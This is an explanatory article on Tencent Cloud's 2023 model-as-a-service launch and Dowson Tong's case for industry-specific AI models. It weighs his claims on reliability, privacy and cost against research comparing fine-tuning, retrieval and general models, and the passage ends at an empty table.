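# Dowson Tong's case for industry-specific AI models and Tencent Cloud's 2023 model service

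## What did Tencent Cloud launch in June 2023, and who is Dowson Tong?

Tencent Cloud is the cloud-computing arm of Tencent, the Shenzhen-based social media and games company. On 19 June 2023 it launched a service for businesses that wanted to use large language models, which are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce language. Customers would start with a model already partly adapted to their industry, such as finance or tourism, and train it further on their own data with Tencent's tools and computers. The industry uses the term model-as-a-service (MaaS) for offerings that let customers use, adapt and run models on a cloud provider's platform.

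Dowson Tong, also known in the press as Tang Daosheng, presented the service. He is a senior executive vice-president of Tencent and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group. He still held both posts in January 2026, when Tencent Cloud (2026) reported his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He is therefore in charge of selling AI to the companies whose needs he describes.

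The launch came about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, a research institute under China's science ministry had counted at least 79 Chinese models with more than one billion parameters each, according to Cheng's *Tencent throws hat into large model ring* (2023). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Baidu and Alibaba had already unveiled general-purpose models, while Tencent's own, Hunyuan, was still in development and would not reach enterprise customers until September. Tencent had already completed a language model with a trillion parameters, though. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* reports that it finished this model, HunyuanAide, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

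### General, industry and exclusive models

A general-purpose model is trained on broad public data and intended for any task. It may explain what travel insurance is, but it probably can't say which policies a particular travel agency sells. An industry model is a large model trained further on the data and vocabulary of one sector. Tencent uses the term "exclusive model" for an industry model to which a single enterprise has added its own data.

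The three are built in sequence. *互联网传媒行业周报* (2023), a Chinese stockbroker's weekly report on internet and media companies, describes how training starts with a general model at large scale, continues on the knowledge of an industry, and ends with instructions specific to one application. Each stage is easier and costs less than the one before, but requires more accurate and better-suited data. A company that could never afford the first stage might therefore manage the last, if its data are good enough.

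That last round is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An example might pair a customer's question with the reply a competent employee would give. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. Earlier training has already covered the language and, in an industry model, the vocabulary of the trade, so fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch.

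Fine-tuning also copies a company's data to the machines that do the training, and the finished model may retain parts of it. This is why customers are interested in private deployment, which means running a model on computers they control so that their data stays there.

### The launch in Beijing

Tencent Cloud presented the service at a technical summit in Beijing. The service was a catalogue of industry models on TI, Tencent's platform for developing AI models. Tencent Cloud called it a "curated store", in the news site TechNode's translation. The catalogue offered more than 50 solutions across ten industries, including finance, culture and tourism, government affairs, media and education. A solution is an application for a particular job, such as answering customers' questions, so the figure doesn't show how many separate models Tencent had trained.

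Jiang's *Tencent jumps on ChatGPT bandwagon by rolling out LLM for corporate clients* names three clients from a post on Tencent's WeChat account: the state broadcaster China Media Group, Shanghai University and Fujian Big Data Group. Tong told the audience that Tencent had launched the 50-odd solutions with clients, and that it would help those clients train models and find more uses for them. He argued that most enterprises want a suitable model at a reasonable cost and don't need a general one.

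The product was less finished than the word "store" suggests. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, said at the press conference that the company's industry model was at an early stage and that Tencent needed partners to teach it how particular industries work. Lv (2023), in *Tencent Launches AI Models Targeting Individual Industries*, judged from the cases on show that the models mainly served existing clients upgrading older applications, with only a handful of new customers. Much of what Tencent was selling in June 2023 was thus joint project work on top of a shared set of models and tools.

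On 7 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Tencent Cloud announced an upgrade that extended its models to financial risk control, simultaneous interpretation and customer service (AASTOCKS, *Tencent Cloud's MaaS platform upgraded again*, 2023). Tencent said the risk-control model was ten times as efficient as traditional methods.

### From industry model to exclusive model

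A customer went through six steps, which one of Tencent's own cases helps illustrate. In a speech at the Shanghai conference, Tong described a customer-service robot that Tencent had built with a leading online travel company (Tong, 2023, *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses*). The robot started from Tencent's "Cultural Tourism Large Model".

Customers began by choosing one of Tencent's industry models. According to the broker, Tencent also supplied a method that took them from that choice to a working application. A company that found nothing suitable could train a custom model on the same cloud service. On the more recent platform, described in documentation from January 2026, a user can deploy a ready-made model from Tencent Cloud's *Model Hub* with one click, query it through a web page, and then start a fine-tuning job from the same library.

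Next the customer prepares what Tong called "scene data", meaning data from the setting where the model will work. For a travel company this would include past enquiries, hotel descriptions and booking rules. Someone then has to label each example with the answer or category that the model should learn to produce. Tencent had labelling tools, but only the customer could supply the records and decide what counted as a correct answer. The broker's report describes the quality of this data as critical to how well the finished model fits its use, which puts much of the result outside Tencent's control.

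The next step, fine-tuning on the TI platform, is the one that needs heavy computing, and the hardware was a large part of the offer. Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and a large model needs thousands of them. Cui points out in *Tencent rolls out LLM for corporate business* that GPU servers are less stable than ordinary ones, so a training run across thousands of GPUs is prone to failure. Few companies outside the technology industry would want to own and maintain such a system.

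In April 2023, Tencent announced a new computing cluster that combined Star Lake servers, which it designed itself, with H800 chips from the American company Nvidia (Lv, 2023, *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push*). The H800 was a reduced version of Nvidia's leading H100, which US export controls kept out of China. According to Chinese insiders cited in The Decoder's *Tencent Cloud launches Chinese language model service*, the main difference is that the H800 passes data to neighbouring chips at half the H100's rate. This matters because the chips in a large training job split the work and must keep exchanging results, and they are idle while they wait for data.

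A week after the launch, Tencent announced Xingmai, a network it had designed to link the chips in the cluster. *Tencent Cloud unveils high performance computing network* (TechNode, 2023) reports the company's claims that Xingmai raises GPU utilisation by 40%, cuts training costs by 30% to 60%, and supports up to 100,000 GPUs. Tencent also claimed that the cluster as a whole had three times the computing performance of the previous generation. It said it had already cut the training time of its trillion-parameter model from 50 days to 11 on the same data, and expected the new machines to cut it to four. These figures are all Tencent's own, and they describe training very large models. A customer who fine-tunes a smaller industry model uses a small fraction of that capacity, so most customers would have benefited indirectly, through the price and quality of the models they started from.

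Tencent's platform included tools for customers to test a model after training it. They let a company put the same questions to successive versions of the model and compare the answers. Tencent claimed that models made this way performed more than 30% better than the solutions commonly used in the industry. A travel company would still need its own test questions to check whether its robot quotes the right cancellation terms, because an average like that doesn't measure it.

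The model is then deployed to real users. For this stage, Tencent offered private deployment, access control, and data encryption. In the travel case, the robot answered holiday-makers' questions, planned trips with transport and hotels, and supplied direct booking links. Tong said it had improved the service and raised sales, but he gave no figures.

Tong told his audience that the work continues after deployment and that a model needs "continuous optimization", so the last step has no end. In travel, for example, prices, routes and hotels change, and a model trained on last season's offers will keep repeating them until someone retrains it or gives it newer information. Tencent supplied tools for this stage to manage the growing body of data and test each new version. The customer needed staff to notice errors and correct the examples, and the ongoing work gave it a continuing reason to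 stay on Tencent's platform.

### The Chinese rules of 2023

When Tencent launched the service, China had no binding rules written specifically for generative AI, the class of systems that produce text, images and other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published draft rules for comment on 11 April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

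The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which is a hard condition to meet because the technology can produce fluent but false statements. Providers would be responsible, as producers, for whatever their systems generated, even if they only gave others access through a programming interface. They would have to submit a security assessment to the regulator before offering a service to the public. If a system produced forbidden content, the provider would have three months to prevent it from happening again, by retraining the model or similar means. For violations not covered by existing law, the draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in grave cases or when a provider refused to make corrections.

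The final version, which the regulator issued jointly with six other government bodies, is dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. The official text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), and an unofficial English translation is AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers remained responsible as producers of online content, but several of their other duties became milder. They must now take effective measures to increase the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate, rather than ensure that it is true. The security assessment now applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and the three-month deadline and fixed fines are gone.

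For Tencent's customers, the most important change was in Article 2, on scope. The draft, in its English translation, covered the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as public services. The final Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and expressly exempt enterprises, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. In the commentary *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) expected the exemption to lighten the burden on companies developing models and reassure those that wanted generative AI for internal work.

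Tong's speech also described Qidian, a Tencent product for managing customer relations, in which sales staff could ask questions about business data in ordinary language. The exemption would seem to cover a company that gives such a tool only to its employees, since that is internal use of generative AI. But the Measures would apply to the travel company's robot, because the public uses it. They define a provider as anyone who offers such a service directly or through a programming interface, so both the travel company and Tencent might qualify.

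Private deployment does not affect whether the exemption applies, because that depends on whom the service reaches, not on whose computers run it. China's general laws on data security and personal information still apply to exempt services. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records must follow those laws even if no outsider uses the model.

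## Why did Tong say that companies need industry models?

Tong made his case publicly three times in 2023, at the Beijing launch in June, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 6 July, and at Tencent's annual summit in Shenzhen in early September. The Shanghai speech is the fullest version, but Tencent's English text of it is edited and includes earlier remarks, so he may not have spoken every sentence that day. The Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* quoted parts of the speech in Chinese the next morning, in *熬夜分析市场的事，就交给大模型吧* (2023), and its wording differs from the English text in ways that affect the argument.

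According to *Wen Hui Bao*, Tong told companies to weigh four things: expertise in their industry, data security, continuous improvement and overall cost. He concluded that building an exclusive model on top of an industry model was "perhaps" the better option. In September, Yicai Global reported his earlier view as "probably a better choice". Tencent's English text omits the qualifier and says enterprises "should" build such models.

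### Reliability

General-purpose models learn mostly from public information, which Tong said at the launch contains "errors, rumors and biases" and lacks professional know-how and industry data. Cheng reports that Tong also warned of too much "noise", which was likely to cause huge legal liabilities or public relations crises. He argued that companies therefore need models made for their industry.

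This premise combines two faults that need different remedies. Suppose a travel agency puts a general model on its website. If the model learned an outdated visa rule from an internet forum, it may repeat the rule to a customer. If the agency has never published its group-booking terms, the model can't have learned them and may produce plausible ones instead. Training on the agency's own records helps most directly with the missing terms. It doesn't delete the visa rule, because further training makes some answers more likely without removing everything the model learned before.

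Whether a chatbot's errors lead to liability depends on who is giving the answer. A travel agency answers in its own name, and customers may book trips based on what it tells them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about visas out of curiosity can check the answer or ignore it. This makes Tong's warning plausible, though Cheng's report doesn't mention any company that had already been sued or embarrassed.

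By September, Tong was putting more weight on the information that general models lack. In *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (Tencent, 2023), he said that businesses have to add their own data so that a chatbot's answers reflect accurate knowledge of what they sell. This claim is narrower than the one about rumours and biases, and easier to defend, because a general model could learn from perfectly clean public text and still not know an agency's unpublished terms.

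### "Noise" and hallucination

A fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources is usually called a hallucination. Tong spoke of errors and "noise", and doesn't seem to have used the word "hallucination" in 2023. It doesn't appear in Tencent's text of the July speech or in the remarks that Cheng, Lv, *Wen Hui Bao* and Yicai Global attributed to him. Tencent did use the term that September, when it claimed that Hunyuan produced 30% fewer hallucinations than Meta's Llama 2, according to Verdict.

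Tong uses "noise" to mean faults in the training data, which can lead to hallucinations in a model's answers. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) defines hallucinations as outputs that appear reasonable but contradict the facts or stray from the context. In the Chinese version of its announcement, the school distinguishes between getting known facts wrong, such as misstating a figure, and making things up where the model has no information. Tong's point about missing trade knowledge fits the second type well.

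But a model can make mistakes even when its data are good. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, told reporters in 2023 that models are designed to predict the next word and will therefore sometimes get things wrong. She didn't think any model at the time was free of hallucinations (Fortune China, *ChatGPT的“幻觉”是否会消失?*, 2023).

At the Shanghai conference where Tong spoke, Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, described asking ChatGPT for the lyrics of Tsinghua's school song a year earlier, when it was still at the laboratory stage. *Wen Hui Bao* reports that ChatGPT made them up. Zhang typed in the correct lyrics, but he still got nonsense when he asked again on several later occasions. A school song isn't confidential trade data, so Tong's explanation doesn't cover this case well.

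An industry model predicts words in the same way, so better data should make its mistakes rarer in the areas the data cover but can't rule them out. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang reach a similar conclusion about the technology as a whole in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值* (2026), and argue that tolerance for hallucination should vary with the setting. Their view implies that Tong was right to hold a customer-service desk to a stricter standard than a casual chatbot.

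### The 80 percent figure

Tong's best-known number comes from the Shanghai speech. *Wen Hui Bao* quotes him as saying that general models can solve 70% to 80% of the problems in 100 scenarios, but won't necessarily meet 100% of a company's needs in any one of them. In Tencent's English text, the models solve "up to 80 percent of problems across various scenarios" but often don't fully meet companies' specific needs. Another article in the same issue paraphrases him as more critical of the models, saying that those that seem able to do everything can often solve only 80% of the problems in an industry, and easily get the remaining 20% wrong, which causes confusion.

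These versions differ on what happens in the remaining cases. Only the paraphrase describes them all as likely errors. A model can also fail to meet a company's need without misleading anyone, by giving an incomplete answer or passing the customer to a human. None of the three versions includes a measurement, defines a problem, or identifies who decided that a model had solved it, so the figure is best read as an executive's rule of thumb.

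Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to how well a general model works for a particular company. The model might handle 95% of the questions that a hotel chain receives but only 40% of those that reach an insurer's claims desk. Tong inferred that a company should close its own gap by adding professional knowledge and data from the setting where it will use the model. In June he had called industry settings the best training ground for large models, according to AASTOCKS's *騰訊雲大模型行業解決方案已在10多個行業落地* (2023). He gave no success rate for exclusive models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

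Tencent's competitors made the same argument. Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, told the Shanghai conference that companies need industry models but can't manage the cost and difficulty alone. He offered to make the models for them, as a chip foundry makes chips to its customers' designs. Tong and Wang's agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since both were selling services to meet this need.

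An example with invented numbers shows why the last fifth of the questions could matter so much. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer questions a day, and an employee needs six minutes to fix each failure. In one failure out of 20, a customer acts on a wrong answer, which costs the company 300 yuan.

| Invented daily figures | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 100 |
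| Staff time to put them right | 200 hours | 10 hours |
| Employees needed, at eight hours each | 25 | 1 to 2 |
| Customers who act on a wrong answer | 100 | 5 |
| Compensation | 30,000 yuan | 1,500 yuan |

The success rate rises by less than a quarter, but the failures and their consequences fall by 95%. A buyer who compares only the success rates could easily underestimate the difference.

The staffing figures assume that somebody knows which answers have failed. If employees had to read all 10,000 answers to find the bad ones, at a minute each, the company would need about 21 people for the reading alone, at either success rate. Most of the saving therefore depends on the model or the customer flagging doubtful answers. A firm with only 50 questions a day would also struggle to justify the expense of its own model, because an 80% success rate would leave ten failures, which one employee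 could clear in an hour.

A wrong answer doesn't automatically make a company liable. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes a January 2026 case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against the operator of a chatbot that gave a user the wrong address for a university campus. Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault. A company that knew its chatbot got one question in five wrong and kept running it unchanged would presumably find it harder to show that it had taken care.

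### Privacy and control

In the July speech, Tong called data the foundation of large models. A company that wants to adapt one has to supply records it wouldn't show to outsiders, and he warned that core and sensitive data could leak during training. He concluded that companies should use models and tools with built-in protection. Tencent's protections were private deployment, access control and encryption. Access control limits who can use the model or see the data behind it, and encryption makes the data unreadable without the key.

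"Control" here means the customer's control over its data, who has access, and where the model runs. AI safety researchers often use the word for measures that stop an AI system from acting against its operators' wishes, but Tong was not discussing that problem.

Tong also said in September that Tencent built industry models on either its own models or open-source ones, depending on the customer's preference, the Bangkok Post reported. An open-source model gives the customer more independence, because a company with a copy can usually keep running it, or hire someone else to adapt it, after leaving the original supplier.

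This part of the argument supports private deployment more directly than it supports industry models. A company could get the same protection by installing an open-source general-purpose model on its own machines, without any industry training. Model size partly connects the two, because a smaller model needs fewer chips and more companies can afford to run it themselves.

Buying an adapted model from Tencent didn't guarantee private deployment, either. From September, customers could also fine-tune Hunyuan on Tencent's public cloud, in what Tencent called a secure environment. They would then be storing proprietary data on Tencent's computers and trusting Tencent's safeguards.

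### Cost

Tong said in June that larger models cost more to train. He also argued, according to Yicai Global, that exclusive models have fewer parameters than general-purpose ones, cost less to train and run, and are easier to optimise. Wu Yunsheng, the Tencent Cloud vice-president who spoke alongside him in June, added that small models can also meet customers' requirements efficiently, according to TechNode.

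Larger language models usually cost more to run because they do more calculations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two calculations per parameter for each token if it uses all its parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters then needs about 200 billion calculations per token, and one with 10 billion needs about 20 billion. A company that answers thousands of questions a day with the larger model would pay for the extra calculations on every answer.

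Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Tencent said that Hunyuan had over 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens, which implies at least about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Fine-tuning a hypothetical model of 10 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of company records would take about 6 × 10¹⁷, or one two-millionth as many, mostly because it uses less text.

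The comparison is less favourable for a company that never planned to train a general model. It could rent one and pay only for its use, while the developer spread the cost of training over all its customers. An exclusive model has to be cheap enough to run, or good enough at its job, to repay the cost of preparing data and fine-tuning. Tong gave no prices with his 2023 figures, so they can't be used to calculate whether it would.

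An exclusive model isn't necessarily small, either. Fine-tuning normally changes the values of a model's parameters but keeps their number roughly the same, so the result is small only if the customer started with a small model. A company that fine-tuned Hunyuan would still have to run a model with over 100 billion parameters.

In June, Tong said that most enterprises did not need general AI, but by September Tencent was also selling them a general-purpose model. According to AASTOCKS, he reconciled the two by saying that different scenarios need different models and that Tencent wanted to help each user pick the most suitable tool. He also said it was too early to discuss the specific commercial prospects of large models.

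### Upkeep

Finally, Tong discussed the work that continues after deployment. He concluded that companies should get the tools for it from a cloud vendor, which would save them time and money on training, operation and maintenance.

Zhang's experience with the school song shows why someone has to do this work. He corrected ChatGPT in conversation, but the correction didn't last. In a company, an employee would have to record the mistake, add the right answer to the training examples or the reference documents, and check that the next version answers correctly without making new mistakes.

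The need for upkeep is a reason to buy Tencent's platform, but it could also be a reason not to have an exclusive model. When a company rents a general model, the developer does much of the retraining, whereas a company that owns an exclusive model has to organise the work itself or pay Tencent to help. Tong answered that a smaller model is easier to optimise. That is reasonable for a single model, but a company with separate models for sales, claims and complaints would have to maintain three sets of data and tests.

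### The travel robot and Qidian

Tong offered two cases as evidence. One was the online travel company's customer-service robot, which he said gave "accurate and detailed answers" and raised sales. He didn't name the company.

The speech contains no sales figures, no error rate for the robot, and no comparison with a general model that had the same information. The comparison would have been especially useful because the robot helped customers book, and a model can't learn tonight's room prices from last month's training data. The robot was probably connected to the company's booking system, and a general model with that connection might also have raised sales.

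The other case was Qidian, Tencent's customer-relations software. Tencent trained and fine-tuned Qidian's customer-service function on an industry model, and Tong said the result was accurate, detailed and "more humanized". He also said Qidian's tool for querying business data spared sales staff extensive software training. He didn't say how often the tool's answers matched the underlying data, or how much training time it saved. Accuracy matters especially here because a salesperson who can't query the data any other way is unlikely to notice a wrong total.

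Tencent published numbers for other products at the same conference, including the tenfold efficiency gain it claimed for financial risk control. Li (2023), in *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race*, also reports Tencent's claims that it could make a two-dimensional digital clone of a person within 24 hours and that its translation model no longer needed millions of training examples. A buyer could have tested these claims, but for the travel robot and Qidian, Tong reported only that the results were good.

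Near the end of the speech, Tong acknowledged that AI raises challenges around "human development, ethics and education", but he didn't describe them. He then said the ultimate goal of AI is to serve industries, people and society effectively. He said more about the risks to a company that uses a model, such as a lawsuit over a wrong answer or a leak of its data.

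## Does the evidence support the argument?

Tong never published a comparison between an industry model and a general-purpose one, but a good test case already existed when he spoke. In March 2023, the financial-data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model. Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and earnings calls, plus general text, according to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a later test of financial reasoning. Few companies could assemble a better archive, so BloombergGPT had an excellent chance of beating a general model at finance.

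### General and specialised models compared

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They ran GPT-4 themselves and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. On each of the five tests the models had in common, both got the same number of worked examples in the prompt.

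| Task (score out of 100) | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts on a given subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company accounts | 76 | 43 | 61 |

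GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons, which shows that a stronger general model could overtake an expensive industry model within months. Financial training may still have helped, since Li, Chan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain the result.

The last column is more favourable to specialisation. These small models, each trained on labelled examples of one task, beat both large models at sorting headlines and finding names. But they were also sensitive to their training data. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on a general collection of text.

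The split between specialised and general models is still much the same in finance. *InvestPhilBench* concludes from the research that specialised training greatly improves performance on simple jobs such as classification, but doesn't close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial certification exams, the two best general models scored 96 to 100 on every exam except the one for tax accountants.

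Open-ended work is much harder. Finance professionals wrote the 220 investment-research tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026) and the 11,543 criteria for marking them. The best openly released model, Kimi K3, scored 46.4%, nearly as high as the leading proprietary models. So Tong's complaint that general models don't fully meet companies' needs is still fair for demanding work, although their low scores don't mean an industry model would do better.

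The most direct recent comparison comes from medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It used 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A total of 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, each between two answers to a question in their specialty, without knowing which systems had written them.

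The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence had its largest margin, 39 points, on the quality of its sources.

But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy also shrank to 14 points on questions from a separate benchmark. Feng and colleagues discuss a study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians from one institution graded answers to questions that came from a workplace version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of tool that the questions came from did better. Doctors may ask different tools different things, so both results could be right.

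Even taken at face value, the OpenEvidence result is stronger evidence for customisation than for industry models. The study compared finished products, so it can't separate the effect of medical training from that of better search, sources or instructions.

Buskila (2026) does separate them, on a small scale, in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. He compared Gemma 3, a general model from Google, with MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 further trained on medical material. Both had four billion parameters and ran on a local machine. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedGemma got 53.3% right and Gemma 3 got 46.4%. Giving the models relevant passages from a medical text collection made no significant difference to either score.

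The specialised model was clearly better at equal size, though it still got nearly half the questions wrong. The advantage mostly disappears against larger general models. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2% and DeepSeek-R1 at 80.4%. MedGemma was strong at classifying disorders and weaker at open-ended tasks such as planning treatment. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from the largest MedGemma, medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns that the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't prove that medical training fails.

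The best evidence for Tong's argument comes from a much more routine task. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that was trained on the hospital's own records to sort patients' online requests. It outperformed both a general model with seven billion parameters and a medical model, HuatuoGPT-II, neither of which had been trained on those records. The study acknowledges that this made the comparison uneven, but a company has the same advantage whenever it has good records of its own and a supplier doesn't. Because the medical model also did worse, the result suggests that for routine sorting a company's own examples matter more than general knowledge of its industry.

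### Why training on new facts can cause hallucinations

Tong advised companies to fine-tune models on their own data, which will often include facts that are new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on new facts affects the knowledge a model already has.

Researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, simple factual questions, such as where a town is, using many prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on questions outside the training set.

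The model learned the unknown facts slowly. They did little harm if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, because the model had hardly learned them by then. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered other questions less accurately. A copy trained only on unknown facts got 26% of the test questions right, down from 38% at the earlier stopping point. Its score on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 96% to 56%.

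Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula, where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

The formula predicts an accuracy of about 44% if a model fully learns a training set of known facts, and about 36% if half the facts are unknown.

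One possible reason is that the training rewards a model for giving answers it has no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different reason, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. When they taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it about places named with random codes did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. A travel company's hotels and resorts have names that resemble those of other places, so training a model on its data may well cause this interference.

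Most of this damage is avoidable. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on facts they already knew by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised a model for drifting away from its earlier answers, the loss was only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A company that only wants to change the form of the answers can also freeze the parts of the model that store most facts. These tests used models of up to eight billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

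### Retrieval as an alternative

Retrieval supplies the facts without changing the model. A company puts its documents into a searchable index. When a customer asks about cancellation terms, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. If the terms change, an employee replaces the document. Retrieval is now the default way for companies to get answers about their own documents, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

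In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with two kinds of training. They tested three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions they had written about 2024 events that the models could not have seen. Guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

| Method | Correct answers across the three models |
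|---|---|
| No help | 28–33% |
| Further training on the raw articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieval | 65–75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81–88% |

Further training on raw text, which resembles the middle stage of the recipe for an industry model, helped least with new facts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers helped most, but the test conditions favored it. The training questions came from the same collection of articles as the test questions, and the fine-tuned models only had to pick one of four options. A customer-service robot has to write its own answer, often to a question nobody anticipated.

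Retrieval also has serious weaknesses. If the search step finds the wrong passage, the model will repeat it. Passages may be on the right topic without answering the question, or they may contradict each other. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites research in which legal search tools hallucinated in up to 33% of cases, despite their vendors' assurances.

The hardest test is a question the documents don't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) included such questions, and systems answered between 0% and 98% of them anyway, depending largely on how each was set up to handle missing information. Longer inputs can make this worse. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), one model invented details about nonexistent things in 10.2% of cases with shorter inputs and 78.6% with longer ones.

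Chinese developers had encountered these problems in practice. *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, a report by Beijing's science and technology commission on industry uses of large models, describes a contest in which companies built systems for real organisations. Retrieval clearly improved accuracy in government and finance, but somebody had to keep the documents current, and outdated or duplicate entries could accumulate. The commission expected fine-tuned models to do better in the long run as the underlying models improved. It also found no way to eliminate hallucination, and reported that most organisations limited their systems to internal staff.

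Tong is right that reliability is a problem, but an industry model is only one remedy and often not the first to try. Retrieval is usually safer for prices, terms and other facts that change. Training is more promising when a company has thousands of past examples of a narrow, stable task, like the hospital's patient requests. A company can also combine the two, using training to set the form of an answer and retrieval to supply its content.

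### Privacy

Tong was right that some organisations won't let their data leave their premises. In the Beijing contest, Bank of Beijing allowed only local deployment for its data, and Beijing Friendship Hospital required developers to work inside the hospital.

But training a model on sensitive data can expose that data to the wrong users, even on a company's own machines. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes its robot on records that include the rates it has negotiated with hotels. The sales manager is allowed to see those rates but customers aren't, and the same parameters produce the answers for both. Access control like Tencent's can restrict who uses the model, but it can't easily restrict who sees a particular fact the model has learned, because training spreads what the model learns across many parameters. The company could instruct the model not to reveal the rates, but a persistent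 user might still get them out.

Models can also memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them word for word, especially passages that occur many times. A customer's name and address could therefore turn up in a reply to someone else. Encrypting the stored records wouldn't prevent this, since the leak comes through the model's answers. Removing the information reliably may require retraining the model without it.

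Retrieval makes these limits easier to enforce. The software can check a user's permissions before it fetches a document, and deleting the document removes it from future answers. The company still has to set the permissions correctly, and the model still receives whatever the software fetches, so it matters where the model runs. The Beijing commission recalls that Samsung employees sent semiconductor measurements and the contents of internal meetings to ChatGPT's servers by using it. Private deployment would have kept this information off those servers.

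A company with enough hardware can download an openly released general model and run it privately, and it no longer has to accept a much weaker model to do so. On *JFinBench*, the best openly released model scored 12 points below the best proprietary one, and about 4 points below when both could use tools. On *FrontierFinance*, Kimi K3, which is also openly released, came close to the leading systems at less than a quarter of the cost.

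Not every organisation has enough hardware, though. The Beijing commission found that hospitals struggled with the cost of buying and maintaining their own computers for AI, and that organisations with weaker IT departments tended to use a public cloud. A small specialised model is attractive for a clinic that must keep its records on site and can afford only one modest machine, so MedGemma's advantage over a general model of the same size is relevant there.

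### Cost

Tong said that exclusive models were cheaper because they were smaller. Rules of thumb support him on computation, since a model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token in use and six in training. Training needs more because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter.

A company might fine-tune a model on 100 million tokens and then use it to answer 10,000 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each including the prompt. The questions and answers would total 3.65 billion tokens a year. The table compares Hunyuan 2.0 with two models that use all their parameters. According to Tencent Cloud, Hunyuan 2.0 has 406 billion parameters but activates only 32 billion at a time.

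| | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | Hunyuan 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
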